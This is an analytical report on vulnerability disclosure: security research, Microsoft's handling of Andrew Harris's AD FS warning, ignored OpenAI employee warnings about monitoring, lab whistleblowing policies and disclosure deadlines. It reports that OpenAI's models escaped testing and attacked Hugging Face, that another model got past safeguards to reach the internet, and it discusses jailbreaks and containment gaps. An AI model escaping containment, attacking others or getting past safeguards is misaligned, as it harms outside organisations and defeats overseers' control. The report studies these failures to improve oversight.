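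### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about software norms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term it took from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who built and published a copy of GPT-2, objected that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI's had lasted several.

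Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were assuming too much, and set out what the comparison depends on. The first factor is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. They excluded the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. An insider who expects a colleague to leak the story eventually could ask the same question.

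Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Almost anyone can use a finished tool, but applying a general insight may take money and expertise. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. More detail brings less skilled people into the zone, which was Culp's complaint about published exploits.

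Defenders may also know already, in which case a warning adds nothing. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws are well suited to disclosure because developers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe compared this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. The imbalance between attackers and defenders is greater still with nuclear weapons, since a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

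Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing much AI research was more like publishing flaws in locks than flaws in software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They warned AI researchers not to adopt the norms of computer security without checking that the conditions behind those norms hold for AI.

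They were writing about research papers, code and models, not about warnings from employees. Their main reason for pessimism, the lack of a workable repair, is weaker for a lab's own security, because a lab can change who has access to its weights far more easily than a society can stop trusting familiar voices. But if a lab can make the repair by itself, the public also has less reason to hear the details. And many insiders will be complaining about something their managers have known for months. More information won't improve the defence in those cases, and the insider needs some way to make the managers act.

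### How often two people found the same flaw

Researchers have tried to measure one of these factors, the chance of rediscovery. Andy Ozment made an early estimate using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which the company credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time. Two studies in 2017 used better data.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, draws on records of more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. All of them used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no vendor had released a fix. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public. The share was about 5.7% in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the whole fourteen years. They estimated that an exploit and its vulnerability survived for 6.9 years on average, although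 a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) approached the question from the vendors' side. It examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found that 12.7% had duplicate reports from different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

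These figures correct those in the July version of the study. Naked Security reported at the time that the authors had used more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. They had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of the duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. By October they had checked the records by hand and counted only cases with two separate parties.

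The gap between the two 2017 studies is unsurprising because they drew on different sets of flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who build exploits in private look for different flaws, using different techniques, than people who report what they find. Herr and colleagues counted only flaws reported to vendors, in popular products that many people were searching at once. Others doubted the RAND figures. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an exploit seller who put the average life of an exploit at about one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws became public. Spies and criminals normally keep quiet about the flaws they find, so both studies probably missed many of the rediscoveries that matter most.

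Both also describe an earlier period, and reports from 2026 describe rediscovery as rising. Even when the figures were new, an insider could not have used them to estimate the odds that a thief would discover a particular lab's careless access reviews. Many people search Chrome for flaws, and all of them can obtain a copy, but far fewer can look inside a lab. The rates are a better guide to how likely others are to find a method for getting past a model's safeguards, because thousands of users may be trying similar methods at the same time.

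### The four weaknesses compared

The table below applies both frameworks to the four kinds of weakness an insider may know about. Neither Swire nor Shevlane and Dafoe discussed these cases, so the entries are judgements about typical examples.

| Weakness | Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Who could use the details? | Who can repair it? | Nearest case in Swire's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
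| Poor weight security | Some states might; most others would not | Skilled thieves | The lab alone; users have nothing to install | Military |
| Safeguards that fail against misuse | Often, since any user can test the model | Even novices, if the notice gives a working method | The lab, sometimes only in part; other labs may share the flaw | Information sharing |
| Poor monitoring or containment of models under test | Outsiders probably not; the model itself might | Mainly the model | The lab; other labs can check for the same gap | Information sharing |
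| Broken safety commitments | There may be nothing to exploit | Nobody, unless the breach exposes a security gap | The lab, perhaps under orders from a regulator | Open source |

Poor weight security is the clearest example of the military case. A broken commitment is nearly the reverse, since regulators and customers can respond to the news while attackers usually gain nothing from it. It belongs beside open source only if regulators and customers count as defenders, which seems fair because they can make the lab keep its word. If the broken promise concerned security, though, the case is closer to the military one.

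Failed safeguards are harder to place, because the effect of disclosure changes with time and with the amount of detail. A way around a safeguard that users already share online is in the public domain, and an insider who repeats it does little harm or good. Disclosing a method known only inside the lab could put a dangerous capability within reach of people who would never have found it. But other labs may have trained their models in similar ways and would want to test for the same failure, so it makes sense to tell them privately, as the FBI might share information with the CIA.

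Poor containment fits the two frameworks least well, since both assume that the attackers are people. A model trying to escape from a test can probe its surroundings many times, quickly and with little effort, and Swire expected secrecy to fail under those conditions. Outsiders may also need a warning about poor containment more than one about poor weight security. For example, the company that OpenAI's escaped models hacked in July 2026 could have used advance notice to protect itself.

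### Publicity as pressure

When a lab guards its weights badly, outsiders can't protect themselves by installing an upgrade, as curl users can, so publicity has to work by putting pressure on the lab's managers. Customers may threaten to leave, or legislators may ask questions, until the managers agree to fix the problem.

Swire wrote in his 2001 draft that openness can make a system's owner more accountable. His example was an imaginary firewall company that fixes its flaws quickly to protect its reputation. Schneier's history of the software vendors suggests that this effect is real, but it is slower and less certain than the effect of a patch. It also depends on people believing the warning, though a notice that omits the details may still put much of the same pressure on the owner.

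A weakness in a nuclear power plant may be a closer precedent than a software flaw, because a plant, like an AI lab, has one operator and could harm many people outside it. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when governments should publish information that terrorists could use. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the effect on security depends on whether attackers are likely to know the information already and whether the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. For an AI lab, the second condition requires somebody with the power to make the lab fix the weakness. If no regulator has that power and customers stay, publication exposes the weakness without getting it fixed.

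Timing makes this worse. Ablon and Bogart found that the private group took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, and 71% of the exploits took no more than a month. Breaking into a lab is a different task, so these figures are only a rough guide. But public pressure may take much longer than a month to produce a decision, a budget and rebuilt access controls. During that time, anyone who had read a detailed warning could be working on an attack.

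### If state attackers already know

An insider might answer that the most dangerous thieves, the intelligence services of major states, have probably found the weakness already, so secrecy would hide it only from the public. Swire gave this argument some support when he wrote that someone facing a determined and capable enemy should assume the enemy knows every known flaw in the defence.

That is sound advice for the people who run the lab, who shouldn't count on secrecy, but it doesn't follow that an insider should publish. Shevlane and Dafoe considered the same reply in the debate over text generation, where the feared attackers were states running disinformation campaigns. They accepted that such states might be able to do the research themselves, but objected to judging the risk only by the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and money. For weight security, a criminal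 group that could steal the weights but has nobody inside the lab would fall in their Goldilocks zone.

The assumption about states may also be wrong in a particular case. An intelligence service may know that a lab's security is weak in general without knowing that one team's access has gone unreviewed for a year, and that detail could spare it months of risky probing. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency. Of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, only one was already public and patched. They warn against reading much into such a small sample, and it can't show what other governments secretly knew. Still, it doesn't support the idea that capable attackers all know the same things.

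An insider can rarely find out what a foreign intelligence service knows, and nobody can withdraw the details once they are public. If the insider has good reason to think that a state has found the weakness, the lab has less time than it thought. That would justify giving managers a shorter deadline and going sooner to someone who can compel them to act, but not publishing the route to the weights, which would leave the state no worse off and help everyone else who wanted to use it.

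## The private report and what happens when it is ignored

A confidential warning helps only if the organisation that receives it acts on it. Software vendors handle warnings through an intake process, in which they receive reports, check them and assign repairs.

### From the inbox to the repair

Intake starts with an address that finders can easily discover, such as curl's page on HackerOne. Someone acknowledges each report, and an engineer tries to reproduce the flaw on a test machine. If that works, the team rates the flaw's severity to decide how soon to deal with it. A named person with the authority to change the product then takes charge of the repair and sets a date for it.

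A reporting address helps little if the vendor's rules exclude the problem. OpenAI's public bounty programme for safety flaws excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, though the company sometimes runs private programmes on particular harms. Anthropic has an email address where users can report jailbreaks and other safety problems. An automatic acknowledgement can also mislead, because it doesn't show that anyone has understood the report.

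The finder benefits most when the company's engineers reproduce the flaw, because managers can't easily dismiss something their own engineers have just seen happen. But insiders at AI labs often report habits or omissions, which engineers can't reproduce, so this step is the hardest to apply to their warnings.

The later steps often failed at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. Former employees told ProPublica, for an investigation published in June 2024, that the center was understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. One of them said that because of the shortage, staff learned to look for ways to close cases without a fix. Staff often promised to address a flaw in the product's next version, even if that version was years away. They also rejected reports by saying that the flaw did not cross a "security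 boundary", a term that at first had no formal definition.

When the center wanted a flaw repaired, it could name an owner, but a product team had to make the repair. Microsoft tied product managers' pay to new products and features that brought in revenue, so they had little reason to hurry.

### Andrew Harris at Microsoft

Andrew Harris worked in a Microsoft unit that helped the company's most sensitive customers after break-ins. In 2016, while investigating how intruders had entered a large technology company, he began studying a Microsoft program called AD FS. It lets employees sign in once and then use nearly everything they need, both on their employer's servers and in the cloud. After months of research, Harris found that an intruder who controlled the AD FS server could steal a secret key from it and forge a login for any user. Cloud services would accept the forgery as genuine, so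 the intruder would leave little trace.

Harris told his supervisors, and one of them sent him to the Response Center. The center declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into one of the customer's own servers, which it regarded as the security boundary. This was a reasonable point about how hard the attack would be, but Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data, and the flaw made that data only as safe as the servers in the customer's own building.

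Harris then went to the team that managed Microsoft's login products. He accepted that a permanent fix would take time, and proposed that customers switch off the single sign-on feature until one was ready. By his account, the team agreed that the problem was huge but did not agree to move quickly. He recalled a product manager describing the outcome as "a business decision, not a technical one." The manager told him that a public warning would alert attackers. Switching off the feature would also disrupt the work of federal employees, who by law had to sign in with smart cards, and might cost Microsoft a Pentagon contract worth billions. It would also give up an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to sign in twice.

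The worry about alerting attackers would justify an embargo while a company repairs a flaw, but Microsoft had only a planned replacement product with no release date. Harris also thought the company could warn customers without giving attackers anything specific.

In late 2017 a security company called CyberArk independently found and published the flaw, along with a demonstration of how to exploit it. Attackers could now read about it, but when Harris went back to the Response Center and the product team, both gave him the same answer as before. Fear of alerting attackers therefore can't have been the main reason for the delay, at least by then.

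The episode also counts against Schneier's claim that publishing everything gets vendors to act. CyberArk's post attracted little attention, and Microsoft did not comment on it publicly. In March 2019, after notifying Microsoft, two researchers from another security company, Mandiant, demonstrated the attack at a conference and released their tools. That did not lead to a fix either. Schneier's argument depends on publicity hurting the vendor, and too few customers seem to have noticed for that to happen here.

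Harris then appealed to senior managers, including the vice president who oversaw both the Azure cloud security division and the Response Center, but they told him to take the problem back to the center. In 2018 he learned that a forged login also got around multifactor authentication, which adds a second check such as a texted code. The center, which by then had a written definition of "security boundary", ruled that the flaw still fell outside that definition. Harris persuaded the New York Police Department in person to switch off the feature, and he posted a vague warning on LinkedIn. He left Microsoft in August 2020. He said that employees who see something badly wrong have "no place to go."

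Four months later, news broke that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. Once inside their victims' networks, the hackers used the flaw Harris had identified to steal data and emails from the cloud. The victims included the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single sign-on feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering the long-term replacement in 2022.

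Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said that forged logins were used in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, and that customers could have done more to protect themselves. His first claim depends on the Response Center's narrow view of what counts as a vulnerability. A flaw that lets an intruder pose as any employee surely fits CERT/CC's definition.

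Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, but three people who worked with him remembered him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The company said its assessment had been reviewed several times and matched the industry consensus. When CyberArk raised the flaw in a private chat among about ten researchers from various companies, the others saw little reason for concern, which gives some support to the claim of a consensus. Switching off the feature would have made it harder for the Russians to move from a victim's own servers into its cloud accounts, where many of the stolen emails were, but it would not have kept them out of SolarWinds.

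On the day ProPublica's article appeared, an NPR interview carried by the public radio station WFDD noted that Smith was accepting responsibility for every issue in a highly critical government report. The report examined a later breach by hackers connected to the Chinese government and found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, which was much the same complaint Harris had been making.

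### The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives

Microsoft had years to act on Harris's warning, while OpenAI had months to act on warnings from its employees. On 29 September 2026, in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman described emails from two employees to top executives. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge their capabilities or to keep them secure. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the start of the article, reports the executives' reply that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no further protection.

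In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The immediate damage was limited, but the models also attacked other organisations.

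The two employees had warned that OpenAI was not watching its models closely enough, and OpenAI then failed to notice for days that its models were attacking another company. Better monitoring might have shortened the attack. But nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the escape, and the published accounts don't show that they predicted one.

In their reported answer, the executives did not dispute the problem. In a software intake process, someone would have checked the monitoring for gaps, rated their severity and set a date for closing them. The only date in this exchange was the models' release date, which the executives treated as a reason against making the repair.

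OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company is committed to security, takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that OpenAI needed to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer summary of the Times article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes from their own tests.

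It may also have been unclear who should handle the warning. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security matter, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks, which made the attack a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. A warning about unmonitored models concerns both the security team and the alignment researchers. If nobody is assigned to it, each group can assume that the other is dealing with it.

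OpenAI's staff had been raising more general security concerns for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees took concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared code does not include model weights.

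In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of those people. The same executive had recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. After years of internal warnings, the complaint seems to have been given a responsible executive and engineers to work on it at about the time of the Hugging Face attack. The story doesn't establish whether the attack caused the change.

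By late September, researchers' concerns had more influence. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet. 凤凰网 reports that the company then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. Earlier in the year, a similar warning had not changed the release schedule.

### Outsiders who reported flaws to OpenAI

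The Times article also describes outside researchers who found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages, see the company's code or view users' chats. They said OpenAI disregarded them at first. The details of two cases partly support that complaint.

Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to help them take over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal store of code. They proved they had access by submitting a harmless proposed change, then stopped. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report, which is very quick. The researchers complained about how OpenAI treated them. The company first questioned their methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote scornfully in a shared channel about how far they had gone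 to make their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

Patrick Wardle's case is a better example of a failed intake. In September 2026 his team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that could let an attacker who had already broken into a device read all of its owner's ChatGPT conversations. The team used OpenAI's official bounty programme, but no one acted on the report. Wardle then contacted friends at OpenAI, as well as Stuckey, who responded promptly and got the report to the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw within the month and paid $500, which Wardle considered low. The company's highest award is $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

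The official address failed in this case, and personal contacts at the vendor replaced it. Most finders don't have such contacts. Pusateri's statement that OpenAI acts immediately on outside reports fits Hacktron's experience much better than Wardle's.

### What each could do next

Both sets of outsiders could show OpenAI a flaw that its engineers could check for themselves. When the official route failed, Wardle could bypass it, and he and Hacktron's researchers could criticise the company in the press under their own names. When its contacts at Microsoft were dismissive, CyberArk could also publish its findings, and it did so in a post that even advertised its own security product.

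The two OpenAI employees had no demonstration to attach because they were reporting that something was missing, and the clearest proof would be an incident that nobody noticed in time. They were also writing to the people who set the release schedule, so their only obvious alternatives inside the company were the compliance team and the board. The Times did not name the employees because they had no permission to speak publicly, and their account appeared only after the attack.

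Harris falls between the two. He was an employee, but he had found an ordinary software flaw that he could sketch on a whiteboard. Customers could protect themselves by changing a setting, so he could help the New York police without waiting for his employer. An OpenAI employee could not have done the same for Hugging Face, because nobody knew in advance which company the models would attack.

The two employees also had less to gain from publishing than CyberArk did, because a vague warning would have been easy to dismiss and a detailed one would have been risky. They therefore depended on the internal process more than any of the outsiders did, so its rules matter a great deal.

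### The labs' own policies for raising concerns

OpenAI published its policy on employee concerns in October 2024, before any other major AI company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations, since it followed a damaging public row. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) surveyed the labs, Anthropic answered that it had a policy but had not made it public. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish one.

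OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The policy divides concerns into two kinds (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct covers breaches of law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment or improper access to systems. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern, so the two employees' warning would almost certainly have qualified as one.

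The company handles the two kinds differently. The table compares them with the software practice that Christey and Wysopal proposed in their 2002 draft.

| | Software flaw, 2002 draft | Misconduct at OpenAI | AI safety concern at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reply** | Within 7 days | Usually within 2 business days | No stated time |
| **Main question** | Is the flaw real, and how can the vendor fix it? | Did someone break the law or a policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
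| **Who reads it** | The vendor, then a coordinator if the two sides can't agree | Company investigators with no conflict of interest, and sometimes a board committee | The compliance team and company experts, and sometimes a board committee |
| **Later answer** | A repair within 30 days, or specific reasons for delay | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no date |

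OpenAI therefore promises a faster reply to an employee who reports a colleague's expenses than to one who reports that nobody is monitoring a dangerous model. Intentional breaches of its AI safety policies are an exception, because they count as misconduct and get the faster reply. But an employee may find it hard to tell whether a breach was intentional, and how the company classifies the report determines whether it owes a reply by a set date.

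The company makes this distinction because it regards safety concerns as matters on which informed people can disagree in good faith, and which colleagues often settle best in ordinary discussion. That is fair for questions like whether a filter is strict enough. But a deadline for answering doesn't oblige anyone to agree with the employee, and a lab could accept the 2002 draft's duty to give reasons for a delay.

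The review's main question is a bigger problem than the missing date. The compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may conclude that the concern is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling. At OpenAI, top executives had read the employees' emails and put the schedule first. A reviewer could have found that the right people had decided and closed the case without anyone testing whether the monitoring worked. Harris had a similar problem when the Response Center followed its own definition and the product team followed its business plan.

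OpenAI's policy has some strengths. Employees can report concerns through an anonymous line, and the compliance team can ask them questions without learning who they are. Serious concerns can reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees may also go to a government authority at any time without telling the company first, and the policy names the California attorney general's hotline as an example. Harris knew of no comparable way to reach a board committee.

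Anthropic has an emergency system for incidents, a general forum for suggestions and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI describes the policy Anthropic published as partial because it covers only breaches of those commitments, and was unsure how it fitted with the company's other internal rules. The policy clearly covers an employee who reports a missed safety test. It may not cover someone who thinks the commitments themselves are too weak, although they can use the suggestions forum.

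Under both companies' arrangements, the first person to read a report works for the lab. When a vendor doesn't act on a report of a software flaw, the person who found it can ask an outside coordinator to look at the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four research groups do assessments on its premises, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees among the procedures. Those discussions might let someone independent hear some concerns, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

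OpenAI also began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues that September, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which models misbehave. That framework helps once a model has misbehaved, but the two employees had written months earlier to warn of a gap in monitoring, before they had seen any misbehaviour. OpenAI's January policy still sets no deadline for taking an unanswered concern like theirs to the board.

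## Embargoes and deadlines that press vendors to act

OpenAI's executives had a deadline for the release but none for dealing with the two employees' warning. Many people who find software flaws give the vendor a deadline by saying when they will end the embargo and publish. Economists have worked out in which cases this threat should speed up a repair, and others have tried to measure whether it does.

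### Why vendors take too long

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model of the choices made by a planner and a vendor. The planner, a body like CERT/CC that acts in the public interest, chooses how long a flaw stays secret, called the protected period. The vendor knows the protected period and decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, but working slowly gives attackers more time, and attacks do more damage once the flaw is public.

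Unlike the planner, who cares about everyone's losses, the vendor cares only about its own, as Schneier also argued. It therefore typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner can respond by shortening the protected period, because the vendor loses more from an unpatched flaw once it is public. Sometimes the vendor then releases its patch on exactly the day the period ends. But the planner can't shorten the period without limit, because a vendor that misses the date leaves its users exposed to everyone who has read the notice.

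Arora, Telang and Xu extended the model to include patch quality and found that a longer protected period does not always improve it, although vendors often say they need time to write good patches. They also considered workarounds, which let some users protect themselves without a patch, as Andrew Harris wanted Microsoft's customers to do by switching off single sign-on. Workarounds let the planner set a shorter period, although users who have one can sometimes make things worse for those who don't. This reason for a shorter period does not apply to the theft of an AI lab's weights, because people outside the lab have no workaround for it.

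### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the published model. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. Repairing the flaw by day *t* costs the vendor *K/t*, where *K* is 8,100, so a repair by day 90 costs $90,000 and a repair by day 45 costs $180,000. Attacks cause losses of *a* = 1 per day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers know about it, and *b* = 4 per day after publication. The vendor bears a share *s* = 0.25 of these losses, and the attacks stop when it releases the repair.

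Without a deadline, the vendor picks the day that minimises its own costs, *K/t + s·a·t*. Waiting one more day saves it about *K/t²* on the repair and costs it *s·a* in losses. It stops waiting when the two are equal:

*t* = √(*K*/(*s·a*)) = √(8,100/0.25) = 180 days.

Now suppose the finder will publish on day 90. Before then, each day of delay costs the vendor $250, which is less than it saves by working more slowly, so it keeps waiting. From day 90, each day of delay costs it *s·b*, or $1,000. The saving on day 90 is 8,100/90² thousand dollars, also $1,000, and it shrinks from then on. The vendor therefore repairs the flaw on day 90, before it can become public while still open.

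The result changes if the vendor bears only 4% of the losses. Without a deadline, it would repair the flaw on day √(8,100/0.04) = 450. Publication raises the vendor's daily cost from $40 to $160, so it would repair the flaw earlier, on day √(8,100/0.16) = 225. With a 90-day deadline, the flaw is therefore public but unrepaired for 135 days.

| Vendor's share of losses | Deadline | Day of repair | Days public and open | Total losses from attacks |
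|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 180 | 0 | $180,000 |
| 25% | 90 days | 90 | 0 | $90,000 |
| 4% | None | 450 | 0 | $450,000 |
| 4% | 90 days | 225 | 135 | $630,000 |
| 4% | 225 days | 225 | 0 | $225,000 |

The 90-day deadline halves the repair time for both vendors, but it increases the damage by 40% with the second. With a 225-day deadline, the second vendor would have finished the repair on the same day without exposing anyone, because that is the earliest deadline it would rather meet than miss. Even the first vendor would miss a 30-day deadline and still finish on day 90. For it to finish in 30 days, repairs would have to become much cheaper, with *K* falling to 900, a ninth of its original value.

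A lab resembles the second vendor if most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. A detailed notice might also raise *b* a lot by showing thieves how to get in. In the example, a lab with a 4% share would meet the 90-day deadline if publication raised the losses to $25,000 a day. Creating pressure this way is dangerous, because the lab might miscalculate or need longer than it planned. The example also treats losses as a daily flow that ends with the repair, but a thief who copies the weights on day 91 still has them after the lab fixes the vulnerability on day 92.

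An insider could instead set an escalation deadline, the date on which an unresolved warning goes to a further confidential recipient rather than to the public. Suppose a regulator receives the warning on day 90 and fines the lab $120 a day until it makes the repair. The lab already loses $40 a day, so delay now costs it $160 a day, the same as after publication. The lab again finishes on day 225, but the attacks do $225,000 of damage instead of $630,000 because the attackers have learned nothing new. A fine of $960 a day would bring the repair forward to day 90. But if the recipient can't impose any cost on the lab, the lab will wait until day 450, as it would have without the escalation.

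### Measuring the effect on repairs

The best-known estimate comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to measure how quickly vendors released patches and how disclosure affected them. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Their 2010 journal version gives the first result as a rate. If a vendor has not yet released a patch, disclosure multiplies its chance of releasing one at any given moment by nearly two and a half. This matches the 2006 figure, since 137% more is 2.37 times as much.

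Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them. If so, a competent intermediary helps get vendors to act, and an insider at an AI lab could use one without any publicity.

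Immediate disclosure gains those 29 days but exposes users from the first day until the patch arrives. A finder who sets a deadline hopes to get most of the speed from the threat of disclosure alone. The estimates don't show how much of that speed the threat would produce, because they measure what vendors did after flaws had become public.

Theory doesn't always favour deadlines either. In 2007 Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan published a model in which a well-chosen disclosure policy always led a single vendor to release a patch, but not because of the threat of publication. A vendor could have sufficient reason to release one even without a time limit. When a flaw affected several vendors, even the best policy could not guarantee that all of them would fix it. The first result fits the worked example, in which both vendors eventually repair the flaw without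 a deadline. A deadline may affect when a repair happens more than whether it happens. The date may matter just as much to an insider at a lab, since a theft could happen before the repair.

In The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), the blogger Derek Jones reanalyzed data from the patching study on flaws from 2001 to 2003. His plot showed that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched longer than those that only the vendor knew about. Jones suggested that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first. To allow for this, he fitted a statistical model that included severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concluded that privately reported flaws took on average 35% longer to patch, and a later version of the model raised the figure to 63%.

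Jones appears to have read this result backwards, so it may not support the original study as it seems to. His model estimates the rate at which vendors patch flaws that are still open, so a number above 1 normally means a faster patch. The 35% increase is for private reports, which would mean that vendors patched those sooner, as his own graph shows. The results from his printed coefficients also vary widely by year. For a flaw of average severity, vendors patched private reports at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001 and 1.4 times in 2002, but only 0.7 times in 2003. Both versions of the model fit the data poorly, as Jones acknowledged of the first, so neither is strong evidence in either direction. They do show how much the answer depends on accounting for which flaws become public.

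Publishing exploit code before a patch exists, however, appears to help attackers without making companies fix flaws faster. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. For about a third of them, someone had published exploit code before a patch existed, which gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Companies' security teams also took longer to deal with these flaws, even after the patch came out.

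Those security teams worked for the companies that used the software, so the study is mainly about installing patches, not how fast vendors write them. It also covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so it leaves out any case where the threat of publication prompted a fix in time. The researchers also cautioned that published exploit code helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so some of the apparent increase in attacks may be an increase in detection. The findings are a good reason to keep exploit code out of a public notice, as CERT/CC does, but they are much weaker evidence against setting a deadline.

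### Project Zero's ninety days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has applied deadlines more consistently than almost anyone. For more than a decade before Google set up the team in 2014, the company's researchers let vendors decide when to publish, and many fixes took over six months while some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The new team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

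A vendor can't prevent publication by rejecting a report from Project Zero. If the vendor says it will not fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with an assessment of the vendor's response. By contrast, Microsoft's Response Center closed the case when it decided that the flaw Harris reported did not cross a security boundary.

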